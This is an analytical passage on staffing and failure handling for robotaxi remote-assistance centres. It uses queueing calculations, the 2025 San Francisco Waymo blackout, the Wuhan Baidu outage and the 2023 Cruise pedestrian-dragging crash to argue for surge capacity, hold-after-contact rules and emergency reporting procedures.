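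The most important assumption is that requests are independent, meaning that one car's request doesn't make another's more likely. A large centre's savings depend on this, because bursts and lulls cancel out only if cars need help for unrelated reasons. The assumption is reasonable on an ordinary day, when a problem such as a double-parked van usually affects a few cars at most. It fails when a single event, such as a power cut, makes hundreds of cars request help at once.

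A company can use its own records to test whether requests are independent. If they are, the number arriving per minute within a given hour should have a variance about equal to its mean. In the Cruise example the mean is about 15 requests a minute, so most minutes should have between seven and 23. If many minutes have 40, the cars are running into the same problems at the same time, and the centre needs more agents than Erlang's formula gives.

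## Preparing for surges, lost connections and vehicles that must be moved by hand

A power cut, a flood or a fireworks crowd can leave hundreds of cars needing help at once, a situation Erlang's formula doesn't account for. The same event may also weaken the mobile network, block the roads that field crews use and overload the emergency phone line, so a company can lose remote assistance and its backups at the same time.

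### Staffing for requests that arrive together

A small calculation shows how much grouping matters. Imagine a centre with so many agents that no car ever waits, and count how many agents are busy at a typical moment. With the offered load of 12 from the Cruise example, the average is 12 whether requests arrive singly or in groups, but the fluctuation around that average is very different. If groups of *n* requests arrive at random moments, and session lengths vary as Erlang's formula assumes, the variance of the number of busy agents is

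load × (*n* + 1)/2.

| Requests per group | Standard deviation | Load plus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 19 agents |
| 10 | 8.1 | 28 agents |
| 50 | 17.5 | 47 agents |

The work is the same in every row, but the last centre needs more than twice as many people as the first. Even 47 agents are too few if every car should get one immediately, because a group of 50 cars needs 50 free agents.

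Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2020), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, study how to staff a remote assistance centre when tasks arrive in batches. Each batch comes from a single car's request. Software simulates many versions of what the car may soon meet and sends each version to a different person. They look for the smallest ratio of agents to batch size that keeps the chance of overload below a chosen target.

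Overload can mean that every agent is busy when a batch of requests arrives, or that too few agents are free to handle the whole batch. The two definitions are equivalent when requests arrive one at a time, but differ a lot for batches. If 50 requests arrive while ten agents are free, 40 must wait, but this is overload only under the second definition. That definition is the sensible one for robotaxis, because waiting cars may be blocking intersections.

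Large fleets normally need fewer agents per vehicle, but Daw and colleagues show that this saving disappears if the batches of requests grow along with the staff. The workload jumps when a batch arrives and falls in between, so tripling both the batch size and the number of agents leaves the risk of overload about the same. A company that triples its fleet in one city should therefore expect to need about three times the surge capacity for a blackout there.

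Daw and colleagues mention disasters as another source of batches, but did not model a city losing power. A blackout is closer to a long overload than to a single batch, because it lasts for hours and a car helped at one dark traffic signal may need help again at the next.

Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, considers an extreme case in which all American driving is automated. On an ordinary day, 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support it. But Boston alone has about 147,000 vehicles on the road at a typical moment. If a lockdown left all of them needing a remote driver at once, the entire national workforce could serve only one in eight. The real shortage would be worse because the operators would not all be on duty at the same time. On Goodall's assumptions, only about 2,400 would be busy at an average moment.

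Those assumptions are one request per 397 hours of driving and five minutes per request. The 397 hours is the average driving time between disengagements for Waymo's test cars in California in 2018, and disengagements are a poor substitute for requests. Cruise's cars had a remote assistance session roughly every half hour in 2023, so 19,072 could be far too low. The lockdown also requires more work than a blackout, because each car needs someone to drive it. If each of the 147,000 cars needed only a 49-second answer, 2,400 agents could respond to all of them in about 50 minutes.

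### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation run by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) gave its timeline of the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some traffic signals were dark from noon, and the cars at first handled them without notable trouble. The company began calling cars back to its depots at about 3 p.m., but only because its own buildings had lost power.

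At about 5 p.m. the number of confirmation checks rose far above normal and agents fell behind. Cars waiting for a reply stood still at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park the cars or bring them in. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

The city's records show trouble well before 5 p.m. The first fire crew reached the substation at 2:20 p.m. and found a Waymo blocking traffic, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's emergency services. Firefighters had to move the car so more units could get in.

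An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. encountered a disabled Waymo on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 and asked it to move the car, then called again at 5:55 to ask when a field crew would arrive. The ambulance was 40 minutes late. Meanwhile, another Waymo completely blocked Grant Avenue and held up a unit on its way to a working fire.

SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, against six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymos blocked public transit vehicles, in one case for 41 minutes. The agency believes its staff left many incidents unrecorded because they were busy with the emergency. It also concedes that it can't easily separate the harm done by stalled cars from that done by the outage.

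### Counting the stalled cars

According to Waymo's figures, 829 of its robotaxis drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and together they had 1,593 "stoppage events", or nearly two per car. The commission defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, misreads these figures when it writes that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled.

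More than 96% of these events ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff or first responders had to retrieve the rest by hand, and SFCTA's figure of at least 63 manual retrievals is consistent with that share. Some of those cars had already parked out of the way. Waymo adds that the total includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers, and that nobody can be sure the car needed help without reviewing each event.

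The count leaves out how long the cars were stopped, so a two-minute stop and a two-hour stop each count as one event, though only the second is likely to delay an ambulance by 40 minutes. Waymo declined to disclose the durations when the city's supervisors questioned it in March 2026. It had at first withheld even the number of stoppages from state regulators, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes, but released it voluntarily three weeks later.

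Waymo stressed that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. If every stoppage had happened at a dark signal, there would have been about one stoppage for every four or five successful crossings. The true proportion was lower, but Waymo has not given enough detail to show by how much.

The cause of the delays is also less settled than Waymo's timeline suggests. Self-driving specialists quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that the blackout had cut cellular service between the cars and the agents. According to Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (2025), a Waymo spokesperson partly confirmed this by attributing some of the delayed confirmations to poor local connectivity. In its January filing, Waymo blamed the delays only on the volume of requests.

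The legal scholar Smith speculated about two other possibilities in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The cars may have rejected everything the agents proposed, or Waymo's system for ranking and assigning requests may have added to the delays caused by the shortage of agents. Waymo has not published the data needed to test either possibility.

### How a backlog builds

As an illustration, suppose 1,500 cars in San Francisco request help at the same moment. Each session takes 49 seconds, as in the Cruise example, and Waymo's roughly 70 agents share the work equally. With no other requests, answering them all takes 1,500 × 49 / 70 = 1,050 seconds, or 17.5 minutes. But those 70 agents serve every city. If ordinary requests keep 60% of them busy, the remaining 28 need nearly 44 minutes to clear the backlog.

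The real stoppages were spread over 11 hours. In that time, 1,593 evenly spaced sessions of 49 seconds each would have kept only two agents busy. The problem must therefore have been that requests bunched together, took far longer than 49 seconds, or included many that never led to a two-minute stop.

Repeated requests are the likeliest way for such a backlog to persist. Let *V* be the number of cars in the blackout, *N* the number of free agents, *s* the session length and *d* the time that a car drives between requests. When every agent is busy, each car gets an answer once every *Vs*/*N* on average. The car spends *d* of that time driving and *s* in the session, and waits for the rest:

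wait = *Vs*/*N* − *d* − *s*.

If the result is zero or less, the agents can keep up. In an invented example with 800 cars, 28 free agents and 12 minutes of driving between requests, each car waits 10.5 minutes per request. The table shows what happens if the company changes one thing.

| Change | Wait per request |
|---|---|
| None | 10.5 minutes |
| Cars ask every 18 minutes of driving instead of 12 | 4.5 minutes |
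| Ten more agents join | 4.4 minutes |
| 200 cars leave the road | 4.7 minutes |
| Sessions become a quarter shorter | 4.9 minutes |

Any two of these changes together would cut the average wait to about half a minute or less. Real waits would be somewhat longer because the formula leaves out random bunching. Still, the formula suggests that a company can do better with several modest measures than with a single large one.

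### Letting the cars decide at dark signals

Waymo's main remedy is to stop its cars from sending most of these requests. Its staff can now mark a region as blacked out, and a new alert warns them when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the supervisors that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

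A single instruction should work very well against a repeat of the same event, because it replaces hundreds of nearly identical questions and takes no agent's time at the intersection. But it also means that agents no longer give each plan a second look.

A car should treat a dark signal as a four-way stop unless a police officer is directing traffic, as officers were in San Francisco that day. An agent might have caught the mistake if a car had followed the four-way-stop rule at one of those intersections. A car can learn from the marked region that the power is out, but not whether an officer is standing in the next intersection. Waymo's November 2026 recall covered intersections under manual control, among other problems. Hogan does not link the defect to the blackout update, and the two may well be unrelated. The recall is still a reason not to assume that Waymo's cars can recognise every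 intersection where the four-way-stop rule doesn't apply.

The 7,000 crossings are not conclusive either. Even if none involved an error, they would support only an error rate below about one in 2,300. Waymo has also not published how many of those crossings an agent had confirmed. The most useful figure would be how often agents rejected the car's plan at a dark signal, because if they almost never did, the checks achieved very little.

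Waymo was probably right to drop the check for a plain dark intersection. A car that waits ten minutes for approval is an obstacle for ten minutes, and agents rushing through a queue are less likely to notice what the car has missed. The case for keeping the check is much stronger when the car detects a person in the roadway, an emergency vehicle or a blocked exit. Those intersections should be a minority, so agents would have time to look at them properly.

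A fleet-wide instruction is also risky because a mistake in it reaches every car at once. If staff mark the wrong area, or forget to remove the mark when the power returns, hundreds of cars could act on false information. The instruction should therefore expire unless someone renews it, and a car that detects a working traffic signal should obey it.

### Triage, reserve staff and early suspension

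Triage, or answering the most urgent requests first, can shift the longest waits to cars parked at a kerb, though it doesn't shorten the average wait. Waymo told the supervisors that it had created a triage-type system, according to SFCTA, though it gave few details.

Ranking requests should take into account which cars are blocking others, as well as urgency. Smith notes that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis, so staff may have to free particular cars before others can move. One resident saw five Waymos crowding the intersection outside his home, according to Fortune. If five cars stand in a single line and agents answer them in random order, they have a one-in-five chance of starting with the car at the front. Software that groups requests by location could send the whole line to one agent, who would release the cars in order and have shorter sessions because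 they would study the intersection only once.

Reserve staff would directly reduce the shortage of agents. In the invented example, 28 agents are free, but the company would need at least 51 to keep up. It could train supervisors and office staff to answer a few common types of request, and pay some agents to be on call. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Reserves help only if they can start within minutes. In San Francisco, the suspension came less than an hour after the surge.

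Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked Waymo how it could justify relying on agents in the Philippines during a local emergency, according to The Voice of San Francisco. For surge capacity, though, distance is an advantage. A blackout in San Francisco doesn't cut power to centres in Arizona or the Philippines, and agents there don't have to commute through the same gridlock.

The remaining option is to take cars off the road. The safety engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure", and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. Waymo's Sam Cooper told the supervisors that the company did not cancel trips at once because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations. PG&E's estimates of when power would return were also too optimistic.

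Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called Waymo and asked it to remove the cars immediately. Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell raise the possibility that his request led to the suspension.

The city's records support Koopman's view on timing. Reports of stalled cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, because empty cars still had to cross dark intersections to return. Companies therefore have to suspend service before agents fall behind. But suspending service also takes away rides when people need them most. The resident who saw the five Waymos was trying to get to the airport, and the outage had closed his train station.

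A partial suspension could avoid much of this cost. The company could stop accepting new trips in the dark area, finish those under way and keep its other cars outside. It should also set the trigger in advance, for example when requests come in faster than they are answered for five minutes, so that nobody has to weigh lost fares against congestion during an emergency.

Waymo suspended its San Francisco service again on 18 November 2026, this time because of flooding. It did so at around 11 a.m., after several cars had blocked intersections, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Forecasts give some warning of heavy rain, so suspending service early would have been easier here than with a substation fire.

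### When the connection fails

Agents and fleet-wide instructions both depend on the network. Smith asks whether Waymo can switch between several cellular networks, or to something other than cellular service. Switching between carriers helps if one fails, but a large blackout may affect all of them once backup batteries at the masts run down. Jamming would have a similar effect, and Goodall lists it as one way a government might stop automated cars.

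A car therefore needs instructions it can follow without a connection. It could keep treating dark signals as four-way stops, decline any manoeuvre that needs a human's permission and look for a legal place to park. It could also infer a regional outage after passing several dark signals in a row, without waiting for staff to mark the area. The software should start looking for a parking place when the connection weakens, before it drops, because a car that has already stopped in an intersection is harder to help.

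Smith would make this part of the definition of a driverless car. He has argued for years that SAE's J3016 standard should set a minimum level of safety for the minimal risk condition. In his view, a system that pauses in an active lane to wait for help, in a way a human driver would not, is arguably Level 3, not Level 4.

More than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped at once in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, some of them on overpasses and elevated roads (Gioino, 2026). The first stalled at 8:57 p.m., and there were minor collisions but no reported injuries, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The police suspected a system failure but did not specify whether the network, a central server or the cars' own software had failed, so the cause may not have been a lost connection.

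Whatever stopped the cars, passengers also had trouble getting help. One car displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came and the passenger eventually climbed out, according to AP. Another passenger spent nearly two hours on a ring road with trucks speeding past on both sides, while the car's help line repeatedly cut off his calls, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. He got through on a different customer service number. A company should run its passenger line on separate systems and with separate staff, because a failure that stops the cars also makes passengers call.

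After the Baidu outage, China suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles, which also affected Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

### Moving a car by hand

When neither the car nor a remote agent can get a stopped car moving, somebody has to go to it. San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct the car with hand signals. If that fails, they talk to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release control so that a firefighter can drive the car away. Each step takes time away from the emergency the crew came to handle.

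The procedure can work quickly. During a mass shooting in Austin in early 2026, a Waymo picking up a passenger stopped sideways across the road in the middle of a U-turn, with an ambulance behind it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* reconstructs what followed from a bystander's video. About 30 seconds into the recording, a police officer arrived and scanned a QR code on the car to contact Waymo. He had access about 30 seconds later, then took nearly a minute, with Waymo's help, to disengage the ADS and drive the car into a parking garage.

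Waymo says the episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance found another route, and the police said the delay had no serious consequences. That was partly luck, since a trained officer was nearby and an alternative route was open.

Waymo had staff free to respond in Austin, but during the 40-minute delay in San Francisco its hotline was already overloaded. A QR code is only a faster way to reach the company, so it fails when nobody answers or the officer's phone has no signal. First responders therefore need a way to unlock and move a car without the company's live approval. This raises the risk of theft, but a physical key or an offline code could restrict access to authorised crews.

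The company's own alternative is to send field crews. Cummings estimates that a stuck robotaxi takes about 20 minutes to clear on average, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. At that rate, the 63 retrievals in San Francisco would have taken 21 hours of crew time, or about two hours for ten crews working without a break. This calculation is rough at best, because the estimate is second-hand and crews in a blackout also have to drive through gridlock. Small crews spread around the city before a storm or a large event would probably arrive sooner than the same crews sent from a depot.

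The supervisors also discussed whether Waymo could pay workers from companies such as DoorDash to help stalled cars. Someone nearby could close a door or clear an object from a sensor, but driving a disabled car out of an intersection requires training and access that a company shouldn't give to whoever is closest.

A manual override is useless if the car has no power. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic near San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of battery and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that the jam lasted for hours. Remote agents could have done little by then. The company could have kept low-battery cars away from the event and sent others to charge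 while the roads were still clear.

### The emergency hotline and AB 1777

During the blackout, San Francisco's 911 dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's first-responder hotline between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. The waits took dispatchers away from their other work while they were handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

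Thirty-one calls in five hours is not many for a hotline. If each call needed three minutes of a Waymo employee's time, the calls would have kept an average of only 0.31 employees busy. By Erlang's formula, two people who did nothing else would leave about 4% of callers waiting. Others may have been calling as well, and the calls probably bunched around 5:30, so Waymo would have needed more than two people, but not many more. The company told the supervisors that the surge in remote assistance requests had also delayed its hotline answers. The obvious remedy is to give the hotline its own staff and never reassign them to the remote assistance queue.

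Waymo had already received a warning on 8 June 2025, when the city issued several messages telling driverless cars to avoid an area. Dispatchers had to call the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text, according to SFMTA. At the March hearing, Cooper admitted that the company had not performed well in December and said it now keeps a line of communication open during large events, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

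California has since turned these expectations into rules. The California DMV's regulations implementing a state law, AB 1777, set both the 30-second limit on answering emergency officials and the two-minute limit on ordering cars out of an area. Officials mark the area with an electronic boundary, or geofence, and no more cars may enter it.

The regulations also require a manual override for first responders and data on immobilised vehicles, and allow the DMV to limit a company's fleet size. Police can issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Each company's plan for first responders must explain how to remove its vehicle from the road, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

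The 30-second limit addresses the hold times. The geofence is less useful once a car is stuck. On Grant Avenue, the city sent messages to avoid the area at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m., and at 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold about the car in the way. Under the new rules, Waymo could have directed its fleet to leave within two minutes, but that car would still have been there. A limit on how long a car may block an emergency route would address the harm more directly, though companies would reasonably want an exception for roads their crews can't reach.

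San Francisco wants regulators to go further and require emergency plans that grow with each company's fleet and service area. Companies would consult the city on these plans, test them in joint exercises and disclose where their cars stall and for how long. Koopman and Cummings also favour extra permit conditions for large fleets. Waymo told the utilities commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's current rulemaking needed to address. This is hard to accept when an ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Waymo may be right that its software fix will prevent the same failure, but an earthquake would block roads and cut communications as well as knock out traffic signals.

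### Who has to move the car

City officials told the supervisors that removing stalled robotaxis is not the city's job. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency management department, said first responders had become "a default roadside assistance" for the cars, which could delay help for people whose lives are in danger. Waymo agreed that first responders should focus on emergencies. Yet it has trained more than 25,000 of them to deal with its vehicles, and it depended on them in San Francisco and Austin when a car was in the way.

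Waymo knew of two cars that first responders moved during the blackout, while the city documented at least four and believes the true number was higher. Smith argues that first responders are in effect subsidising the development and operation of automated vehicles.

A workable rule would require the company to keep enough crews to move its cars within a time limit, and charge it for every car that the city has to move instead. The charge would give the company a reason to hire more crews, and it has no such reason while the city does the work for free. The rule would also let firefighters and police move a car themselves, because they can't wait for a contractor when a street is blocked.

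## Handling a collision: the 2023 Cruise case

A robotaxi that has stopped in traffic should usually move out of the way, but after a collision someone may be underneath it. On 2 October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then pulled forward about 20 feet with her trapped under it. Remote agents appear to have connected to the car while it was still moving.

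The public record of this crash is unusually detailed. Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how the company had dealt with regulators, and Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff, but no regulators. The public version of Exponent's report leaves out details that Cruise treats as confidential. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combines the two reports into one timeline and advises readers to assume that both show Cruise in the most favourable light possible.

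### Before the car hit her

At about 9:29 p.m., the Cruise car, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. When the light turned green, both drove towards the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection. A woman stepped into that crosswalk against her signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. It carried her on its hood and roof for nearly two seconds, then threw her into the Cruise car's path, and the Nissan's driver fled.

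The Cruise car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. Koopman argues that this may have broken a California rule requiring drivers to slow down, or do whatever else is necessary, to protect a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for a possible collision or how one could affect the Cruise car's lane.

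The pedestrian landed about 21.5 feet in front of the car, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Exponent calculates that the car could have avoided her only if it had started braking by the time she landed. It started about half a second later and had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it hit her. Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, while Koopman says the car had enough time to stop. Both can be right, because stopping in time required an almost instant reaction, and people usually need more than a second. If the car had slowed down when the Nissan struck her, 2.9 seconds before the second impact, it would have had a much larger margin.

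A remote agent could not have done anything useful in those 2.9 seconds. But after the second impact, the car only had to stay where it was, and a person would have had time to check whether it could move safely.

### The nine seconds after contact

The table lists the car's movements beside what people did that night. The times for the car come from Exponent, and most of the others come from Koopman's timeline.

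| Time after contact | Vehicle | People |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Hits the woman at 18.6 mph | – |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her | – |
| 1.78 s | Stops | – |
| 1.83 s | Starts to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph | – |
| Within 5 s | Still moving | Remote agents connect |
| 5.8 s | Detects mismatched wheel speeds and begins to stop | – |
| 8.8 s | Comes to rest about 20 feet further on | – |
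| 2 minutes | Stationary | A bystander's call reaches emergency dispatchers |
| 8 minutes | Stationary | Emergency crews on the scene ask the agents to keep the car still |
| 20 minutes | – | Cruise grades the crash as minor |
| 2 hours | – | Cruise raises it to its most serious grade |
| 6 hours 16 minutes | – | An engineering director tells colleagues that the car moved with her underneath |

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly based on what the car had hit and where the impact was. It distinguished motor vehicles and other large objects from people and other small objects, and treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible person. In this crash, it correctly classified what the car had hit.

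The car's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. It inferred the location from tracking data recorded just before the impact, when the car's laser sensors detected almost nothing of the woman except a raised leg, bent towards the next lane. After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there, but after a side impact it was supposed to stop in the outermost lane.

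The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it started moving to reach that lane. It would probably have stayed still if the software had correctly identified either the impact or the lane.

While moving, the car failed to recognize several signs that it was dragging the woman. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop, and the ADS briefly detected the legs without classifying or tracking them. At 3.8 seconds, the traction control reacted because her body was resisting the car's movement. The car finally stopped because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software misclassified as a vehicle fault. According to Quinn Emanuel, chief executive Kyle Vogt told colleagues it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet, since its programming allowed it to continue for up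 to 100 feet or a full block.

This last stop took three seconds from at most 7.7 mph, although Exponent calls it immediate. The car had earlier stopped from 18.6 mph in 1.78 seconds. Koopman attributes the difference to the type of fault response, which slowed the car gradually. Slowing gradually is reasonable for a car with a faulty sensor, but here it prolonged the dragging.

### What waiting would have changed

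If the car had stayed still from 1.78 seconds until a human released it, it would not have dragged the woman unless an agent had wrongly told it to move. By Koopman's timeline, the agents would have connected about three seconds later to a stationary car, and would not have needed to react quickly. Both impacts would still have injured her, and fire crews would still have had to free her.

The agents' judgement would have mattered in deciding whether to release the car. In interview notes that Cruise staff took eight to ten days later, one agent recalled seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV" and hearing the bumps. Someone who had seen that would presumably have kept the car still. The technology writer Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report quote a staff discussion from the morning after the collision, in which staff explained the pullover by saying the car had "detected" a minor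 collision. If the agents' screen had displayed the same label, a less attentive agent might well have relied on it and approved a pullover.

It is also unclear what the agents could see and when. According to Koopman, they connected within five seconds, partway through the pullover. But Cruise's chief operating officer, Gil West, wrote the next morning that the car had moved "before RA [remote assistance] connection". Matt Wood, the director who discovered the dragging, wrote that data from the first remote session showed the car almost beside the Nissan and then driving on. These accounts are compatible if the session included stored footage from before the connection. In that case, the agent who saw the car "already pulling over" may have been watching the pullover after it had happened.

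The sources also disagree about the first video clip, a low-resolution, three-second clip that the car sent within seconds. Koopman writes that it included only the collision, while Luu describes it as the three seconds immediately after, with sound. If Luu is right, the clip would have included a little over a second of the pullover. A clearer 14-second clip followed three minutes after the crash, but it ended before the car moved again.

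Quinn Emanuel could not resolve any of this with the two agents whose recollections appear in the notes. It learned of them only after Cruise announced mass layoffs in December 2023. One declined an interview and the other did not respond.

### When a car should hold still

A car that touches something that might be a person should stay where it is until a human has established where that person is. This rule should apply whenever the software detects contact and classifies the object as a possible person, both of which Cruise's software did correctly. The decision should not depend on the side of the impact or the position of the lane edge, which Cruise's software got wrong.

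Koopman makes much the same argument. He thinks the car should have needed at least the remote centre's approval before moving again, and that the position of everyone nearby, including anyone who might be underneath, should be unambiguous first. The Cruise car had tracked the woman for more than half a minute before it lost her, and a pedestrian who vanishes from tracking next to a car may well be under it. The agent should therefore have to find the person on the video, or have someone in the street confirm where the person is, and should not release the car just because no one is in view.

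If the connection fails or nobody answers, the car should still stay put, with its hazard lights on, until a person at the scene clears it to move. A car that is on fire or stuck on a railway crossing might need an exception, but the software would have to detect the danger with very high confidence before moving the car away from someone it might have hit.

This rule conflicts with San Francisco's demand that Cruise's cars stop blocking traffic. That August, a long line of them had blocked streets in the North Beach district. Koopman suspects that such criticism encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly after a collision. He has no direct evidence of this motive, though Cruise's recall report describes the post-collision manoeuvre as a way to minimise disruption as well as safety risks.

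A car stopped in a live lane is a hazard, so the pressure to move it comes from safety as well as convenience. But when the car has just hit a person, moving it could make the injuries worse, and any ambulance nearby is probably coming to that car. After a minor scrape with a parked van, the car can reasonably pull over if it is certain that it touched only another vehicle.

The delay from holding is also small. Suppose a fleet's cars touch a possible person or small object once every 100,000 miles, and an agent takes two minutes to clear each car (both numbers are invented). Over ten million miles, 100 holds would block lanes for a total of three hours and 20 minutes. By Cruise's most pessimistic estimate, the flaw in its software would have led to about one collision with a risk of serious injury over the same distance. Even if the true risk were ten times lower, it would be reasonable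 to accept about 33 hours of blocked lanes to avoid one such collision.

### What the agent needs to see and do

Neither of the first two clips showed where the woman was after the car's final stop. An agent deciding whether a car may move needs to see the scene as it is now, so the car should send live video as well as a recording that runs from before the impact to the present. It should also put the most useful camera view first, since an agent who looked only at the road ahead could have missed the woman. In this crash, the most useful view was the wide-angle one of the car's left side, where her legs remained visible.

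The display could also list what the software has detected but cannot interpret, such as a pedestrian it has lost track of, an unexplained wheel slip or a bump. None of these proves that someone is under the car, but together they should make an agent suspect it.

Cruise later gave NHTSA a more confident account of what its cars and agents could detect. According to notes of a meeting on 3 October, an official asked whether remote assistance could detect that the pedestrian was trapped, and then whether the sensors could. Wood answered yes to both. Exponent found that the ADS neither classified nor tracked the pedestrian after the impact. A sensor can record a person's legs without the software recognising them. Wood's answer may therefore have been true of the sensors, but it was not true of the ADS, which moved the car.

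Agents also need a command that stops a moving car at once. It is unclear whether Cruise's agents had one. West mentions an "e-stop" in his message, which could mean that someone pressed an emergency stop button. But Exponent attributes the final stop to the wheel speeds, so West may have meant the car's automatic response.

A stop command would have helped little in this case. If an agent had connected at five seconds and taken two to three seconds to react, which is typical for a driver facing an unexpected hazard at night, the command would have arrived at seven or eight seconds, when the car was already slowing. But if the wheels had not triggered a stop, the car would have taken about seven seconds to travel the remaining 80 feet of its permitted 100 at 7.7 mph, and an agent could have prevented much of that movement. The command is worth having as a backup, but it can't replace the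 hold.

### Calling for help and reporting the injury

A bystander's call alerted San Francisco's emergency dispatchers two minutes after the crash. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors contacted them, and says the company was lucky that someone else did. If the street had been empty, the woman might have lain under the car until Cruise's staff arrived, at least ten minutes after the crash.

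Agents should therefore call emergency services whenever they have reason to think a collision may have injured someone, without waiting to confirm the injury. A needless call takes up a dispatcher's time, but failing to call can delay an ambulance. Cruise's agents were in Arizona, where an ordinary 911 call would normally reach a dispatch centre there, so a company with distant agents also needs direct numbers for the dispatchers in each city it serves.

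Informing the company proved harder. At 9:49 p.m., nine minutes after firefighters began using heavy rescue tools to free the woman, Cruise's incident team graded the crash "Sev-1", for minor collisions. It raised the grade to "Sev-0", which covers moderate to major injuries and deaths, at 11:31 p.m. Koopman traces the first grade to the remote assistance centre but finds no explanation for it. Since the grade determined how many people the company alerted, the mistake probably delayed a serious response by nearly two hours.

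The evidence of the dragging was scattered among people and systems that were poorly connected:

- The remote assistance centre had data from the session, which Wood used to work out at 3:45 a.m. that the car had moved.
- A contractor at the scene saw blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the car and took more than 100 photos and videos. Cruise told him to bring in his phone instead of uploading them to the usual channel, which he believed was to protect the woman's privacy. They reached the company's database at 2:23 a.m.
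- The complete 45-second video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system sent no notice until it had processed all of the car's other data. Staff received the link at 6:28 a.m.

Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that Cruise's employees knew of the dragging on the night of the collision. Koopman points out that the remote agents were contractors, so this finding doesn't cover them. There is no sign that anyone at Cruise spoke to the agents about what they had seen until an internal review on 10 October.

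Cruise had a written plan for serious incidents, but staff abandoned it because it was "too manually intensive", according to one person Quinn Emanuel interviewed. About 20 people joined the first online meeting, and the company alerted up to 200 more after raising the incident's grade. The discussion soon turned almost entirely to correcting news reports that blamed the Cruise car for the first impact. The extra people did not help much, since none of them had the job of asking the agents what had happened.

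After a collision like this, a short, fixed report from the agent would work better than a long plan. The agent could state whether the car touched a person, where that person is now, whether the car moved after the first contact, and whether someone has called emergency services. The agent should be able to answer "unknown", and any unknown answer about a person should put the incident in the most serious grade until somebody rules out an injury. One named manager should receive the report, confirm it and speak to the agent. This would take a few minutes and cause some false alarms. In the Cruise case, just asking whether the car moved after the first contact could have saved up to six hours.

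### What Cruise told regulators

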